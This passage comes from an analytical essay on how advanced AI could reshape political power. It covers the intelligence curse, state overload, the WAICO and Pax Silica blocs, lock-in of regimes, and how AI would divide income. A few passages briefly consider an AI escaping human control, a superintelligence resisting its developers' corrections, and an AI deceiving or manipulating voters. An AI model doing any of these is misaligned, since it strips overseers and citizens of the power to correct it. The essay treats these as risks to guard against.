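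Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Oil began to hurt democracy when governments captured the profits, but private companies now receive most of the profits from AI. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, whose work Ross reviews, studied five oil-rich former Soviet states and found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. If the same holds for AI, private ownership would help protect against a rentier state, but it would not stop very rich owners from buying influence.

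That creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to share the gains. Taxing AI companies heavily or nationalising them would bring the money to the government, and oil became politically harmful once its revenue went to governments. Paler's field experiment in Indonesia, which Ross describes, gives this concern some support. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. But the findings on existing democracies suggest that the danger is greatest where citizens already lack control over the government. China is more worrying than Denmark because AI revenue could help the Communist Party resist a future demand for elections.

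### Power without work

Pensioners are an apparent counterexample to the argument that citizens lose power when their work is not needed. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to anger them. Since 2011, Britain's "triple lock" has raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent, except for one year when the government suspended the earnings part. Pensioners get this treatment because there are many of them and they vote.

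Someone who believes in the intelligence curse can reply that pensioners live among workers, who pay for the pensions and support them partly because they expect to retire themselves. The state also still needs those workers, so it has to maintain the institutions that pensioners rely on. A country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position would be different. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the example of pensioners is still evidence against the idea that governments listen only to people who produce something.

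People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote, so an unemployed majority could elect a government that taxed AI and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but mean less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise them, and voters might get most of their information from AI. A government that needed its citizens less would also risk less by curbing their rights. This explains how votes could lose their value, but it doesn't establish that they must. Somebody would still have to weaken the courts, the press or the elections, and citizens could resist while they had the means.

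A third objection is that AI companies would ruin themselves by putting everyone out of work, because they need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. But a company doesn't get richer by paying its own customers. If it gives people $100 and they spend it all on products that cost the company $30 to make, it gets its $100 back but is $30 worse off. In a slump, when factories would otherwise stand idle, business might support payments to consumers. In the long run, owners could sell to each other. Drago and Laine point out that land, energy and computing power would still be valuable to people who wanted to colonise Mars or live in luxury.

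The companies' need for legal protection is a stronger point. An AI company depends on courts to enforce its contracts, on police to protect its data centres, and on the government's permission to operate. Officials who could make Anthropic take its best models offline in June 2026 can also collect taxes. Carvalho expects the government to depend on the AI companies too, because a government that has lost its income tax would have to strike a deal with them and give them a say in how it spends the money. In either case, the company depends on the state rather than on citizens, which helps citizens only if they still control the state.

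Being needed for their work has not reliably protected citizens so far. China's economic rise depended on hundreds of millions of workers, who never got to choose their government. Democracy in the United States weakened sharply in 2025, while most adults there still had jobs and paid taxes. Their work gave them some bargaining power, but they would have had to organise to use it.

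## Fragmentation within states and between blocs

Citizens gain little from controlling a government that can no longer carry out its decisions. This kind of fragmentation within states and a split between rival blocs can each occur without the other. The American and Chinese governments could both be firmly in charge at home and agree on nothing. A hundred governments could sign the same AI treaty, though half of them might be too weak to apply it.

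### How AI could overload a state

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond describes what might happen if AI improved quickly while the American government hardly changed. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. A company does a job itself when finding, bargaining with and monitoring outsiders would cost more. Hammond thinks governments grew for the same reason. People living near a factory could in principle negotiate with its owner over the smoke, but having the government tax the pollution is cheaper.

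AI lowers all of these costs, so private companies could take over work that only governments could do before. Hammond gives the small-scale example of New York's taxi trade, which a public commission controlled through licences. Ride-sharing companies offered ratings and tracking instead, and by his figures taxis fell from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years.

AI also gives public institutions more work than they can handle. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers shut down a website by flooding it with requests. People use AI to file many more lawsuits, and AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit. New medicines arrive faster than the regulator can assess them, so patients buy them on a grey market. People with disputes turn to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read all the evidence in an afternoon.

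A fairly small increase in demand could overload a court. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950. If AI raises the number of new cases by 20 per cent, to 1,140, the backlog grows by 140 a month. After five years, a new case would wait more than eight months. People who can afford private arbitration would leave first, and they would have less reason to support spending on the courts.

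Hammond expects security to follow the same pattern. Airports can search bags and scan faces because travellers accept this as a condition of entry. If AI gave many more people the means to spy on or attack each other, neighbourhoods and even cities might be run like airports. By the 2040s he imagines three kinds of country: police states and rich monarchies, failed states, and open societies with highly capable digital governments. In his scenario, the United States survives as a patchwork of local jurisdictions, some of them flourishing.

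He calls this informed speculation. It also matters for authoritarian control, because he expects governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty to be tempted by totalitarian methods. If a company later trained a system that might escape human control, there might be no public body strong enough to stop it.

### Whether AI strengthens the state instead

The court in the example could also use AI. If AI let it decide 20 per cent more cases, it could handle 1,200 a month and no backlog would form. Hammond's argument therefore depends on governments adopting AI more slowly than the people they deal with.

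In their work on the narrow corridor, Bullock, Hammond and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between people who use AI to see what others are doing and people who use it to hide. Digital money has already helped both groups. Electronic payments have helped shrink the black market in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers a new way to hide the source of their money.

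Hammond reports some historical evidence against his own view. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905, and found that the federal bureaucracy grew once politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. Hammond replies that the Constitution limits what the government may monitor and that private companies adopt AI much faster than the government does, so he still expects a "net weakening" of liberal governments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* raises the opposite concern, that AI will help officials expand the welfare state.

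The taxi example is also weaker than it looks, because New York kept its power to make the rules even after ride-sharing companies took most of the taxis' customers. The city's commission still licenses ride-sharing drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-sharing cars and set a minimum rate of pay for drivers. Similarly, the United States has had more private security guards than police officers for decades without becoming a failed state. How much work private companies do is a poor measure of fragmentation if they still have to obey the law.

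Overload is most likely to appear first in courts, tax offices and inspection agencies, because they have to deal with millions of separate cases. The American government's power over Anthropic in June 2026 doesn't settle whether they could cope, since officials had to deal with only one company and one order was enough.

Better software alone won't prevent fragmentation within a state. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Estonia, which Hammond discussed as a model in an interview with Forethought, built the procedures along with the technology. Its agencies exchange data through a common system, and for many of their records, citizens can check which officials have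 looked at them. A government that did this could become more capable while remaining under its citizens' control.

### The division between states

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. A council makes its decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO's three priorities are to help poorer countries build up their skills and technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. None of these requires members to adopt a common law.

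WAICO's founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Belarus, Serbia and ten African countries. Democracies such as Brazil and South Africa are also founders, so WAICO is not simply an autocratic bloc. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU member stayed out. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined within weeks. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's people, but their populations add up to closer to two-fifths.

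China was the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. WAICO was then still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China has promised 5,000 training places over five years. If the members shared them equally, each would get fewer than 30 a year.

Two experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) disagree about how much WAICO matters. Michael Caster, of the free speech organisation Article 19, thinks it could normalise state control of information, because officials who train together tend to take the same ideas into other international bodies. Veronika Blablová thinks it mostly brings together what China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and equipment countries adopt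 than through documents. Her view fits the evidence better so far, since WAICO has little activity of its own.

The United States launched a rival group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other things that AI depends on. By June 2026 it had 24 members, according to IANS's *PaxSilica alliance expands to 24 countries* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined both groups, according to the membership lists in Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026). An Indonesian minister told reporters that the two were "not necessarily at odds". More than 100 of the UN's 193 members belonged to neither group that summer, even if every EU country is counted as a member of Pax Silica.

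Export controls divide the world more sharply than these memberships do. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. It has since used the chips partly as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The United States also relaxed its limits on the United Arab Emirates after support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

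China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases. Exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

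### Signs of cooperation

The two governments are also talking. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

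The incident channel may prove more useful than the statements. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to each other. It made a misunderstanding easier to correct, though it didn't end their rivalry.

Wider talks have produced agreement mostly on measures that require little of governments. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China. A year later it created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can bind a government. In September 2026 ministers from the G20 group of large economies, including China, issued a joint statement in favour of innovation and training workers, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

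Autonomous weapons are a harder subject. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. They gave experts two years and left open whether the result would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from international organisations, recommends cooperating on specific subjects instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles. The incident channel fits this advice because governments can warn each other about a malfunction without agreeing about democracy.

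### How rivalry could favour authoritarian control

Rivalry gives governments a reason to keep secrets. The American tests that identify covered frontier models are classified, partly because publishing them could help hackers. But this secrecy means that officials who cite a foreign threat to ask for more power also hold the evidence for it. In the late 1950s, many American politicians said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the photographs were secret, so voters could not know this.

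A foreign threat can also justify emergency powers. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government tightened airport security and expanded surveillance. Hammond points out that the fear of Islamist terrorism later faded, but the measures stayed and the government used some of them against domestic threats. Competition over AI may not have a clear end, as a war usually does with a treaty or surrender, so nobody would know when to give the powers back.

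Rivalry between states has sometimes expanded rights. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination was useful to Soviet propagandists. Governments at war have also offered rights to people whose work and military service they needed. But the wish to look better than a rival does little to protect rights when important decisions are secret, and governments will have less reason to offer rights in return for service if machines do more of the fighting.

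Smaller countries also risk depending on one supplier. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that companies such as Huawei hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, and that this gives Beijing leverage. He also warns that Chinese language models might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use them. American suppliers create dependence too, as Europeans found when they lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

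A supplier's leverage depends on how easily its customers can leave. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from one supplier's AI. A rival's AI would be worth 90, and switching would cost 5, so switching would leave the country with 85. The first supplier can demand concessions worth up to 15 before the country does better by switching. If the country has no alternative, the supplier can demand almost 100.

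Open-weight models reduce this leverage. A government that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing and retrain it to remove some of the censorship. The government still needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and it may not get the next version.

### The case for several blocs

The bargaining example also supports keeping more than one bloc, because a country with two possible suppliers has to give up much less than a country with one. Basu finds that developing countries have used Chinese products without endorsing China's vision of AI and remain willing to work with the United States and the EU. The advantage of having two suppliers disappears if each bloc makes its members promise not to deal with the other.

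However, a government's freedom to choose between suppliers does not necessarily make its citizens freer. If the EU refuses to sell surveillance systems without safeguards, a ruler can buy them from another supplier. Competition between suppliers then strengthens the ruler against foreign governments and people at home.

An older argument is that having several powers protects freedom because no single one controls everywhere. Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, which he thought would become a "soulless despotism". Thomas Hobbes fled England in 1640 and wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and when the book made enemies there, he went home. Under a single world government he would have had nowhere to go. Separate states also let people compare how governments perform. East Germans could watch West German television, which made it harder for their government to pretend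 that life was better in the East.

But the protection depends on another state admitting the refugee. AI could also help governments track critics who have left, as the users in OpenAI's Operation Peer Review case tried to do. Europe's many states gave dissidents refuge, but they also fought each other for centuries.

Suppose a single world government would have a 40 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian. If the world instead had three blocs of equal population, each with an independent 40 per cent chance, the chance that all three became authoritarian would be 6.4 per cent (0.4³). If secrecy and emergency powers raised the risk in each bloc to 70 per cent, the chance that all three became authoritarian would be about 34 per cent, still below 40. But the expected share of people living under authoritarian control would be 70 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the single government.

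| Arrangement | Chance that nobody is free | Average share of people under authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|
| One world government | 40% | 40% |
| Three blocs, low rivalry | 6.4% | 40% |
| Three blocs, intense rivalry | 34% | 70% |

These percentages are invented, and real blocs would influence each other, but the example shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree about rivalry. Someone who mainly fears a permanent worldwide tyranny may prefer three hostile blocs to one government, while someone who cares most about how many people are free may not. Three blocs with little rivalry do at least as well on both measures.

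### Harmful fragmentation and ordinary pluralism

Differences between countries or institutions are not harmful in themselves. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and the United States mostly doesn't, which costs companies some money but lets each electorate choose its own rules. Two businesses that take a dispute to private arbitration harm no one else if a court can still overturn a fraudulent award.

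Private arbitration becomes harmful when one side had no real choice about it. A tenant who can only be heard by the landlord's AI judge, because the public court would take years, has lost the protection of a shared law. Private security adds to the government's protection when the guards answer to the ordinary courts, but it also becomes harmful if it replaces that protection, as when guards decide who may enter a district and the police dare not challenge them.

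Fragmentation between states does the most damage when a problem crosses borders and governments have no agreed way to deal with it. China and the United States can keep different laws on political speech indefinitely. But if an AI agent from one country attacks the other's hospitals by mistake, both governments need to know quickly that it was a mistake.

WAICO and Pax Silica are ordinary pluralism as long as countries can join both, as Kazakhstan has, or neither. Export controls are more mixed. A government has good reason to keep a dangerous model from hostile armies, but the American order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days, also cut off friendly countries without warning. This inconvenienced most users, but it would have been much more serious for a country whose tax office or emergency services relied on the affected models.

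## Whether a political outcome can become permanent

Rival blocs can make peace, and citizens who lose power sometimes win it back. Lock-in, which makes a political order or set of values very hard to change for a very long time, would prevent such recoveries.

A regime can be durable without being locked in. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but a coup or a war could still bring it down. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of the future as locked in when an extremely well-informed observer, previously unsure how it would turn out, would now consider only a few possibilities likely. The paper rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's simpler definition, that the feature is almost impossible to change, because it doesn't specify who must be unable to change it. For example, an AI system guarding a constitution might be able to change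 it but never want to.

A regime can be very durable without being locked in. One with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 600 million (0.98^1000). If five dangers contributed equally to that 2 per cent and AI removed four of them, the annual risk would fall to 0.4 per cent and the regime would last 250 years on average. That would be terrible for anyone living under it, but the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be less than 2 per cent.

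The result changes if the danger keeps shrinking. If a regime has a 40 per cent chance of falling in its first century, and that chance halves each century after that, the chance that it never falls is about 39 per cent. A regime can therefore become locked in without being secure from the start, as long as it keeps becoming more secure.

Citizens can also remain unfree when one regime replaces another. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes and found that about half of all regime changes led from one autocracy to another.

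### How authoritarian regimes end

Authoritarian regimes have ended through the leader's death, splits in the elite, revolt, economic failure, and defeat or pressure from outside, often several of these together. AI would affect each of them differently.

A dictator's death ends the regime less often than people tend to expect. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left office in other ways, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Good Authority reports that only 30 per cent of the regimes that fell after a death gave way to democracy. That is about three of the 79 cases. Even where power depends on one person, the regime survives that person's death about 80 per cent of the time, according to an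 interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

These figures leave out changes within a regime. The Soviet Union counts as a survivor of Stalin's death in 1953, but his successors released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. AI could slow this kind of change if it helped scientists extend leaders' lives, or if a leader left power to an AI system that didn't age. Longer lives alone might have little effect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

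The political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes two threats to dictators, one from the people they rule and one from the elites they rule with. In Portugal in 1974, army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted four decades. AI that replaced officers would remove many possible plotters, but the few people who controlled the AI could still turn against each other. Coups could become rarer but much faster, because if one of these people gained sole control of the machines, the whole army might change sides at once.

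Surveillance and robot soldiers would make revolt harder, though a regime that already terrorises its people would gain less from these tools. Economic failure helped bring down Indonesia's President Suharto in 1998, but a ruler whose AI companies kept earning money could keep paying the security forces through a slump that impoverished the rest of the country.

AI protects a regime less against foreign enemies than against other threats, because other states can have AI too. Germany's defeat ended Nazi rule after 12 years, and in 1979 Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. A regime could rule out being overthrown from outside only by becoming much stronger than every other state, or by joining with them.

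### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan made outside rivals central to his chapter "The totalitarian threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes, as he uses the term, try to remake how people think and live, whereas ordinary authoritarian ones mostly want to stay in power. His argument runs as follows:

1. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat, even while millions starved. The problem came with their successors, who were unwilling to keep paying the price in lives and wealth.
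2. The successors lost faith largely because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.
3. A regime can protect its officials' faith by closing the borders, but it then falls behind and foreign powers may eventually overwhelm it.
4. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It would have no freer neighbours to envy and no rivals to keep up with, so it could safely stagnate.

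Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would prolong totalitarian rule. He worries more about brain scans and other technology that exposes secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and about technology that extends the leader's life.

Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses from very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent is more informative than any single estimate because it shows how much his fear depends on world government.

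A reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) objected that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to blame, and so would lose a common excuse for emergency powers. That might make a tyranny harder to establish, but it would do little to remove one that already had obedient machines.

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem below the careers organisation's top priorities because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. Nick Bostrom suggested to Bryan Caplan that an AI breakthrough might let one country do this without anyone's consent. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

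### The technical case for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues ask what would be possible once AGI existed, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution could then pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals could be almost anything, from a religion to a ban on certain weapons. The case has three technical premises:

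1. Computers can preserve a detailed set of goals without losing information.
2. Developers can build AI systems that pursue those goals and do not drift away from them.
3. An institution that already dominates the world can use these systems to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. A constitution is a short text, and the people who wrote it cannot say how it applies to something they never imagined, but a stored AI mind could answer new questions. Computers protect data by comparing copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong in about one in 80 million cases. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying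 them all.

The second premise is less certain, as Finnveden and colleagues accept, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue its developers' goals. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because a dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability and inspect it slowly, without fear of competitors. But a system learns as it works, and learning might change its goals. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each differently, and compare their answers. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

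Fresh copies would still need to be briefed on a changed world before they could judge it, and the briefing might change their views. A very cautious institution could ban troubling ideas, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. Like Caplan's closed borders, these measures are safe only if the institution has no rivals.

The third premise assumes that an institution has achieved dominance, which would be the hardest part. A dominant institution could run far more AI systems than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt is about hacking. Nine copies protect against separate accidents, but one attack could corrupt all of them if they share a security flaw.

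They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they concede that almost nobody may want an institution that can't be changed later. A dictator who handed power to an incorruptible guardian would be bound by it too. But rulers don't have to choose permanence all at once. Those who wanted security for a few decades might build most of the institutions that permanence requires, and later rulers could extend them with little extra effort.

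### A constitution for the world

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat lock-in as a near-term problem. They think that AI that can do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so governments would have to make lasting decisions before they had time to learn from mistakes. For example, two countries might build a treaty into the AI that controls their armies and remain bound by it after both regretted it.

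One argument is that rapid growth could lead to global government in two ways. One country or coalition might become stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree on stronger institutions to manage the dangers. With no competing states and AI to enforce it, a world constitution might last an extremely long time. A few people working in a hurry could therefore decide how everyone after them is governed.

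Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, considers the possibility that the first AGI project simply becomes the world government. If its AI quickly made itself much more capable, the project could disarm other states and stop them from building their own. The note says this scenario strengthens the case for a project with these features:

- Several democratic governments run it, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can resist.
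- The arrangement is explicitly temporary, and members renegotiate it after a set number of years.
- Each country has a fixed share of the votes, weighted partly by population. Otherwise a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens.
- Countries outside the project get major benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

The note excludes authoritarian countries from the project partly because 64 per cent of people in a 24-country survey thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But most of humanity would then have no vote in a government that might rule it. The project's promises would also be hard to believe, since it would be strong enough to break them.

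The time limit has a precedent in Intelsat, an international satellite consortium that began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. But Intelsat's members kept their own armies and could have built rival satellites. Members of a world government might have no such leverage when they renegotiated. Fixed votes are also a small lock-in, according to the note, because the shares could become very unfair as populations change.

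### Disloyal machines and redundant citizens

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Part of his argument is that such states govern through fear of punishment, which does not work on AI agents. They also depend on loyalty to the party or nation, which a machine can only simulate. And AI agents can copy themselves and move across borders, beyond the reach of any police force.

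A ruler doesn't need machines to feel loyalty, however. Rulers use fear and ideology because their followers have interests of their own, and they would need neither if developers could make AI reliably obedient. Veitch's objection therefore depends on the same unsolved problem as the second premise of the lock-in argument. If developers fail, the ruler may lose control to the machines or to whoever hacks them, but citizens would not necessarily become freer.

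Veitch also makes an economic argument. Rulers who don't hold free elections often justify their power by delivering growth. The growth expected from AI would come from replacing workers, so achieving it would leave such a ruler with many unemployed and angry citizens.

The danger that unemployment caused by AI poses to a government is real but may be temporary. A government whose economy was booming could pay people who had lost their jobs, as the Gulf monarchies support their citizens with oil money. The government would be most vulnerable if AI replaced office and factory workers long before it replaced the police, who might have unemployed relatives among the protesters. Once machines did the policing too, unemployment would threaten the government much less.

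Changes in technology are a more lasting obstacle to lock-in. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that freezes technology risks a similar surprise, while one that keeps innovating has to trust new systems it understands less well than the old ones. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could control innovation everywhere. No great power can do that while several remain.

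### Whether to lock in democracy

The same tools could protect a democracy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It would make the way people decide permanent and leave the decisions to them. Germany's constitution already forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy, but people have to enforce the ban, and they might fail.

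Machines that enforced the rules perfectly could also block improvements. After the American Civil War, Congress required most of the defeated Southern states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before they could regain their seats in Congress. The amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. An AI enforcing the original Constitution might have rejected those ratifications because the states had acted under pressure.

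*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any person, could defeat the army, ignore the legislature and rule at will. Democracy might survive if AI progressed slowly and many people controlled it, or if the ASI itself refused orders to violate people's liberties. But an ASI that refused such orders from everyone would have to resist its own developers, who then couldn't correct a mistake in how they had defined democracy. It would also stop people from replacing democracy with something better.

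A short list of prohibitions would be safer than a complete constitution. An AI system that refused to help cancel an election or imprison legislators would block the most common routes to dictatorship while leaving most of politics open. Voters could renew its instructions periodically, perhaps every 20 years, though each renewal would give a would-be dictator an opportunity. This arrangement would stop short of lock-in, accepting some risk of tyranny so that voters could fix mistakes.

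### Whether liberal institutions would still be needed

Some readers of the essay doubt that liberal institutions would make sense alongside ASI. One argues in a comment that the rule of law exists mostly because people cannot fully trust their government. Fixed rules sometimes give bad results, but they limit the damage officials can do. Many rights serve the same purpose. Americans protect hateful speech, for example, partly because they don't trust officials to decide which speech to ban. On this view, a benevolent superintelligence could judge every case on its merits and tell people in advance what it would allow, so nobody would need fixed rules.

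This argument depends on the system being benevolent. Citizens would have to know that it was, and would stay so, before they gave up the means to remove it. If it deceived them or its developers had made a mistake, citizens would find out too late to remove it. A wise system could persuade people and wait for their consent, and the only drawback would be some delay. Suppose that giving up the power to overrule the system would bring people a benefit of 5 if it was good and a loss of 100 if it was bad. They should give up that power only if they were more than 95 per cent sure that the system was good.

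Even if people were certain of an AI's motives, they would still have to decide what it ought to do. People disagree about religion, how to raise children and how much the rich owe the poor, and greater intelligence doesn't determine whose interests should give way. Voting lets people settle such questions as equals, and many value governing themselves even when someone else might do it better.

Another reader makes the more troubling point that ASI could manipulate voters into choosing any outcome without breaking any law. That is a reason to protect voting rather than give it up, by restricting how AI may influence voters and having several independently controlled systems that can expose each other's manipulation.

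## How advanced AI would divide income

Whether a political order lasts ten years or a thousand, how well people live under it depends partly on how the economy divides what it produces. Economists who study AI usually begin with what would happen if governments left taxes and benefits alone. The arithmetic starts from an identity:

labour income per person = output per person × labour share

Suppose AI raises output per person from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Labour income stays at 60, so people who live on wages gain nothing from the growth, while capital income rises from 40 to 240. With the same fall in the labour share, labour income would drop to 40 if output only doubled and rise to 200 if output grew tenfold.

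How much most people gain from the extra capital income depends on who owns the capital. If the richest tenth of households own 70 per cent of it and earn a tenth of the wages, their income in this example rises from 34 to 174. Everyone else's combined income rises from 66 to 126, but only those who own capital share in the increase. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) developed a theory in which automation widens inequality through the returns on wealth as well as through wages.

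### Replacing workers or helping them

The labour share depends heavily on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If firms use 20 per cent more equipment per worker when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, the elasticity is 2.

In a standard model of production, capital and labour income start at 40 and 60, and then change like this when capital per worker grows k times:

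capital income / labour income = (40/60) × k^(1 − 1/elasticity)

The table shows what happens if capital per worker grows tenfold and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Labour income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | 156 | 94% | 146 | 10 |
| 1 | 251 | 60% | 151 | 100 |
| 2 (easy to swap) | 348 | 32% | 112 | 236 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 13% | 60 | 400 |

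If machines can't easily replace workers, adding more machines soon leaves too few people to operate them. Owners then compete for workers, so wages rise and the return on each machine falls sharply. If machines can easily replace workers, they stay useful as they multiply, and their owners take most of the gains.

Labour income doesn't fall in any row, because adding machines of the same kind doesn't make a worker less productive. Wages would fall only if the technology itself changed so that a machine could do a worker's job for less than the worker earns.

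### Two models from 2026

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask what stays scarce as AI improves. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and it needs thinking, which people or AI can supply. More thinking is of little use without more equipment, and the reverse. They work out where income goes in the long run if policy doesn't change:

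| Scenario | Labour | Physical capital | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool that people use | Keeps a stable share | Keeps a stable share | Share falls to zero |
| AI does some essential tasks alone, but not all | Keeps a stable share | Keeps a stable share | Share rises for a time, then falls to zero |
| Transformative AI does every essential task | Share falls to zero | Takes almost everything | Share may soar, then falls to zero |

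In the middle scenario, inequality would rise during the transition, perhaps for a long time, and then return towards its old level. If making a medicine took ten steps and AI did nine of them at almost no cost, the tenth would account for most of the cost and most of the income. Workers would move into the jobs that AI couldn't do and earn more there. This outcome depends on there being at least one essential step that AI can't do.

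Even in the third scenario, AI software earns nothing, because it can be copied onto any suitable machine and so only the machines are scarce. If so, the lasting fortunes would go to the owners of data centres and robots rather than to companies that only design models. But Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and they leave out monopoly. A company that controlled the only good model could charge far more than that. They also assume that ownership of each input stays as unequal as it is now, and they attach no dates or probabilities to the scenarios.

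Their model treats human work as a single input. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide it by how each worker's job relates to AI:

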